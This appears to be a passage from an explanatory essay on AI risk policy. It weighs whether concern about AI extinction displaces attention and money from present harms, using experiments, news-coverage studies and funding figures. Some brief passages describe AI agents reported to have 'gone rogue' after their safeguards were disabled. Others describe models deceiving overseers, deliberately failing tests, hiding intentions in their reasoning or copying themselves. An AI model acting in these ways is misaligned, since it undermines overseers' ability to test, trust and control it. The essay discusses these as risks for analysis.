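A belongs in either report only if the faulty system uses the kind of advanced AI they cover, not an older statistical program.

Monitoring suits B while governments have plenty of time to respond. As power becomes more concentrated, that time shrinks and the damage becomes harder to undo, so B should move to the cell for pre-deployment safeguards. But by then thousands of firms would already be using the systems, and there would be no single release to postpone. Monitoring protects people from B only if a government decides beforehand which findings will make it act.

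### Setting a budget

A government with $100 million to spend could use the grid from Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh to decide what kinds of work it needs, such as a fraud-reporting service, a yearly survey of jobs, a laboratory that tests models before release and an audit team for benefits systems. But the grid doesn't show how to divide the money among them, because it has no rule for weighing urgency against consequences.

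A government can rank risks differently for urgency, funding and strictness of rules. The cost of dealing with scams grows with their number, while a testing laboratory costs about the same whether it finds one dangerous ability or ten. A government could therefore spend most of its $100 million on fraud and still forbid the release of a model until the laboratory had finished testing it. But the grid has no numerical thresholds, so two officials could put C in different cells, and the cell determines whether C gets a laboratory or a place in the yearly survey.

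The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more useful to governments that disagree about values, since they can use the same evidence and weigh it differently. It expresses the hope that a clear understanding of the risks will let institutions act in proportion to each risk's severity and likelihood. It leaves the weighing to the reader, and for C the result depends almost entirely on which experts the reader believes.

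Hurried readers may also mistake section length for an intended ranking. Loss of control has the longest of the eight sections on particular risks, at about eight pages, while the effects on jobs get about five. The difference may only reflect how much explanation each subject needs.

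## Whether concern about extinction displaces concern about present harms

The **displacement claim** is that the attention, money or effort now devoted to the risk of human extinction would otherwise have gone to harms that AI is already causing or will soon cause. A report can give eight pages to loss of control without shortening its five pages on jobs, but parliamentary sessions and most budgets can't expand to fit another topic.

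The claim is hard to test because it depends on what would otherwise have happened, which a government's accounts don't show. Suppose a government spent $50 million on reducing present harms last year, and this year spends $60 million on that and $40 million on keeping superintelligence under control. If it would otherwise have spent the whole $100 million on present harms, concern about extinction has displaced $40 million. If it would have spent $60 million on them anyway, nothing has been displaced. If it would have kept the budget at $50 million, concern about superintelligence may have added $10 million to spending on present harms.

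The claim that concern about extinction displaces concern about present harms can be about public attention, political agendas, money or engineering effort, and it may be true of some and false of others. For example, a newspaper reader can easily worry about both dangers, but time an engineer spends working on one is not available for the other.

### The claim and the reply

In *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026), Wharton School professor Ethan Mollick says people should obviously worry about an apocalypse. But he fears that if the panic settles on "it's going to kill us all", nobody will be able to discuss anything else. He would like governments to encourage firms to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them, and he wants more thought about what AI could do for schools and health care.

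The science writer Philip Ball made a harsher version of the claim after the warnings of September 2026. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) accepts that the people who issued the warnings were sincere, but cites the policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, who thinks such warnings may obscure fraud, deepfakes and other current dangers, whether or not anyone intends it. Ball also thinks the warnings misdirect blame. Reports that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue" at Hugging Face made the agents seem responsible, when OpenAI had turned off safeguards and left them a route to the internet.

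AI ethics researchers were arguing that concern about extinction displaces concern about present harms years before 2023. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) traces the argument to a 2016 article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, who worried that misguided fears about AI would send resources in unproductive directions. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, based on interviews from before ChatGPT, one expert said that stories about superintelligence are easy to tell, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. The argument became much more prominent in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* recounts how the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued that putting hypothetical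 harms first shifts money and legislative attention away from existing ones.

Concern about extinction is now said to distract from different harms than before. The ethics researchers were mostly defending research on harms from biased or faulty systems, such as the stopped benefits (harm A). Mollick is more concerned about effects on jobs and schools, which are closer to the concentration of work and power (harm B).

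*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of the claim into three steps: hype and investment have grown, talk of extinction caused the growth, and the growth drew attention away from present harms. The second step is doubtful because ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear of AI. However, the paper accepts that technology executives could distract from current harms by resisting regulation while offering to regulate themselves.

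Others reply that the two concerns can support each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues, much as Kasirzadeh does, that present harms can make other existential risks worse, so work on them can serve both purposes. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* advises readers to assume that claims of distraction are generally false. That presumption seems too strong. News coverage of extinction may displace stories about unrelated topics, such as football, or stories about present harms, such as biased hiring, and only evidence can show which is more common.

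### Five headlines

The best evidence on public attention comes from three online experiments that Hoes and Gilardi ran in 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Participants in three of the four groups read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The fourth group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers.

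Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm is within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how reading the existential headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks results that remain statistically significant after adjusting for the large number of tests.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | — | +0.25* |
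| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | — | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | — | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | — | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of ending humanity, though the June result was weaker on a ten-point version of the scale. If they had displaced concern about present harms, the figures in the other three rows would be negative. Five of those six are positive, though only one of the five is statistically significant.

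The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, which just missed statistical significance after adjustment (p = 0.051). It deserves to be taken seriously, but the larger June study didn't reproduce it. The published June figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a small fall but not with one as large as May's.

In every group in the June study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if existential harm means human extinction. The ten-point scale may have been too limited to separate extinction from a very large disaster, as the MIT panel's top level was.

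### From opinions to budgets

The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction for a few minutes doesn't make people stop caring about bias or jobs, but they can't show what months of such coverage would do. They also let participants rate every danger highly, whereas displacement happens when people have to choose between dangers. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings and petition signatures in the first two studies, which would come closer to a real choice, but their published test of the claim uses the ratings.

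Legislatures constantly have to choose which issues to spend time on. If a committee holds ten hearings a year and gives three to loss of control, it has seven left for everything else, no matter how worried its members still are about discrimination. Public opinion limits this a little, because politicians have a reason to act on what voters still care about, but voters rarely notice which hearings a committee didn't hold.

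*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against displacement in individual minds, but leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and expertise. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. The experimental results and this argument could both be right. Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

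Warnings of extinction may also do less to move people to act than either side assumes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for campaign and policy organisations, argue that such warnings haven't produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They find that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. If that still holds after the summer of 2026, a campaigner who worries most about harm C, permanent loss of control to a superintelligence, might do better to talk about harm B.

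### What newspapers cover

Talk of extinction did not take up much space in the news between January 2022 and October 2024, which suggests that it was not crowding out other concerns. This finding comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which used GPT-4o to find and classify 47,731 mentions of harm from AI in English-language articles from 27 countries. Two of the researchers had already sorted a sample of 1,060 by hand, which provides a check on GPT-4o's classifications.

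| Category | Share of all mentions | Share of the hand-sorted sample |
|---|---|---|
| Societal risk, such as job losses, deception and election interference | 31.1% | 28.2% |
| Legal and rights-related risk, such as discrimination | 19.2% | 16.0% |
| System and operational risk, such as unreliable automated decisions | 14.2% | 12.2% |
| Existential risk | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Concentration of power | 1.0% | 2.1% |

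These categories don't match the three kinds of risk used so far. Deception by a fraudster counts as societal here but would be an operational risk in the earlier division, and harm A could fall under either system failures or rights.

GPT-4o also recognised 95% of the existential mentions in the hand-sorted sample but only 49% of those about system and operational risk. The printed instructions to the model define existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently because of a copying error, so the model seems to have used the label rather than the definition. The hand-sorted figure of 3.6% is therefore reassuring.

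An article can mention several harms, so the shares of articles are higher, at 50.6% for societal risk and 7.2% for existential risk. By either measure, extinction received little of the coverage. If every existential mention had been removed and the other categories had divided the space in proportion, each would have grown by less than 4%. The concentration of power got even less coverage than extinction. That matters for B, although newspapers covered its economic side heavily.

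Coverage varied with politics and region. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles and left-leaning ones in 6.8%. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, sorted coverage from six countries into the MIT repository's seven domains, one of which combines unreliable systems with dangerous capabilities. About a fifth of American articles fell into that domain, but left-leaning outlets tended to write about guardrails that are easy to break, and right-leaning ones about the annihilation of humanity. A regulator who looked only at the total could mistake worry about existential risk for worry about ordinary malfunctions.

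Both news studies leave out articles behind paywalls and end almost two years before Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, so the shares of coverage they report may be badly out of date. Classifying articles from autumn 2026 in the same way would test the claim better, because a sudden rise in coverage of extinction would show whether coverage of other AI risks fell or also rose.

Some audiences hear much more about extinction than newspaper readers did. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions that guests drew on the Lex Fridman podcast, a popular interview show about technology. Of these, 209 were about existential risk (87 of them optimistic), 120 about jobs and 98 about human relationships.

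The guests' disagreements about existential risk came mostly from different forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, and seldom from different values. Yann LeCun, who expects people to manage the danger, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control is impossible, both regard extinction as unacceptable. This helps explain why the dispute over displacement is hard to resolve. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will see $40 million for superintelligence research as money diverted from present harms, while someone who thinks the danger is likely will see it as overdue.

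### Political agendas

The evidence from governments is mixed. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects such as misuse of the most advanced models and loss of control, and one covered effects on society, including democracy and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation. Days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that addressed discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as the dangers of the most capable models. President Trump rescinded the whole order in January 2025. In that case, concern about one kind of harm hadn't displaced concern about the other, and opponents of regulation rejected both kinds of protection.

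Britain's AI Safety Institute is a clearer example of a changed agenda. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its priorities would include weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Bias, a present harm, lost its place on the agenda, as the displacement claim predicts, but this is weak evidence that fear of superintelligence was the cause. Fraud and child sexual abuse, which remained priorities, are crimes people already commit with AI, and the new name made national security more prominent than human extinction.

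The same caution applies to the EU's delay of its rules for high-risk uses of AI. To show displacement, someone would need evidence that officials would have kept the original date if they had been less worried about frontier models.

### Money and people

Nobody seems to publish consistent figures for spending or staff by type of AI risk, across companies, governments and charities, for the years before and after the warnings of 2023. Such figures would be difficult to compile because some work applies to both present and future risks. For example, a tool that detects false statements by a model could catch an invented legal case today or a deceptive superintelligence later, so the salary of the engineer who builds it could be counted under either type of risk.

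The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021. In August 2023, after that spring's warnings of extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work that mostly concerned present harms. These public examples are evidence against an immediate loss of funding, but they are too few to represent the field and don't show what the same funders would have given if nobody had mentioned extinction.

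Money for preventing extinction also needn't come from work on present harms. If OpenAI hadn't added its new monitoring, for example, it might well have used the computing power to train models or serve customers, which wouldn't have helped the claimants in A.

A 2025 network study by Roytburg and Miller found that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly cite others in their own field. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the competing meanings of "AI alignment", take this as evidence that the two communities are fairly insular. Separate communities may duplicate work or miss each other's results. But citation patterns can't show whether one field grew at the other's expense, because two fields that ignore each other can both expand.

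### When one repair doesn't help with the other

The two concerns are most likely to conflict in engineering, because some work on one danger does nothing about the other or makes it worse. Jha and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two sources of harm. **Harms from incompetence** occur when a system is bad at its task, as when the program in A wrongly stops payments. **Harms from misdirected competence** occur when a system is very good at pursuing something people don't want, as in C.

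False statements by chatbots, or "hallucinations", are an example of how concern about present harms can conflict with concern about extinction. Someone worried about misinformation wants fewer of them. Someone worried about an AI takeover may hesitate to reduce them, because a model with a more accurate picture of the world, including its own situation, could be better at deceiving its overseers or deliberately failing a test. Reducing hallucinations could therefore make a takeover more likely unless engineers also add safeguards against deception.

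| Engineering work | Effect on harms from incompetence | Effect on harms from misdirected competence |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing false statements | Helps | Could increase the ability to deceive |
| Training a model's written reasoning to look acceptable | May remove offensive text | Could teach the model to hide its intentions |
| Filtering the training data | Can reduce bias | Can remove dangerous knowledge |
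| Outside testing before release | Helps if the tests look for errors | Helps if the tests look for dangerous abilities |

The last two rows show that conflict isn't inevitable. Jha and colleagues accept that the two camps can share projects of this kind, but doubt that the camps' aims mostly coincide. Testing can serve either camp, but a laboratory with time for only one set of tests must choose between checking whether a model discriminates and checking whether it can copy itself to another computer. A policymaker who orders an "alignment audit" without saying what it should check may get the wrong tests.

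B doesn't fit neatly under either heading. A system that replaces workers reliably, lawfully and as its owner intended is neither incompetent nor, from the owner's point of view, misdirected. Making AI more accurate could even speed B up, because employers are more willing to rely on accurate systems. An engineering team could therefore solve both A and C without reducing B.

Jha and colleagues do not measure the size of these trade-offs. Reducing hallucinations might add a lot to a model's ability to scheme, or so little that the objection to it would be trivial. They propose measuring how often work that reduces hallucinations also improves the abilities a deceptive model would need. An AI company could do this by testing for hallucinations and those abilities before and after each change, which would cost far less than tracing where a government's $40 million would otherwise have gone.
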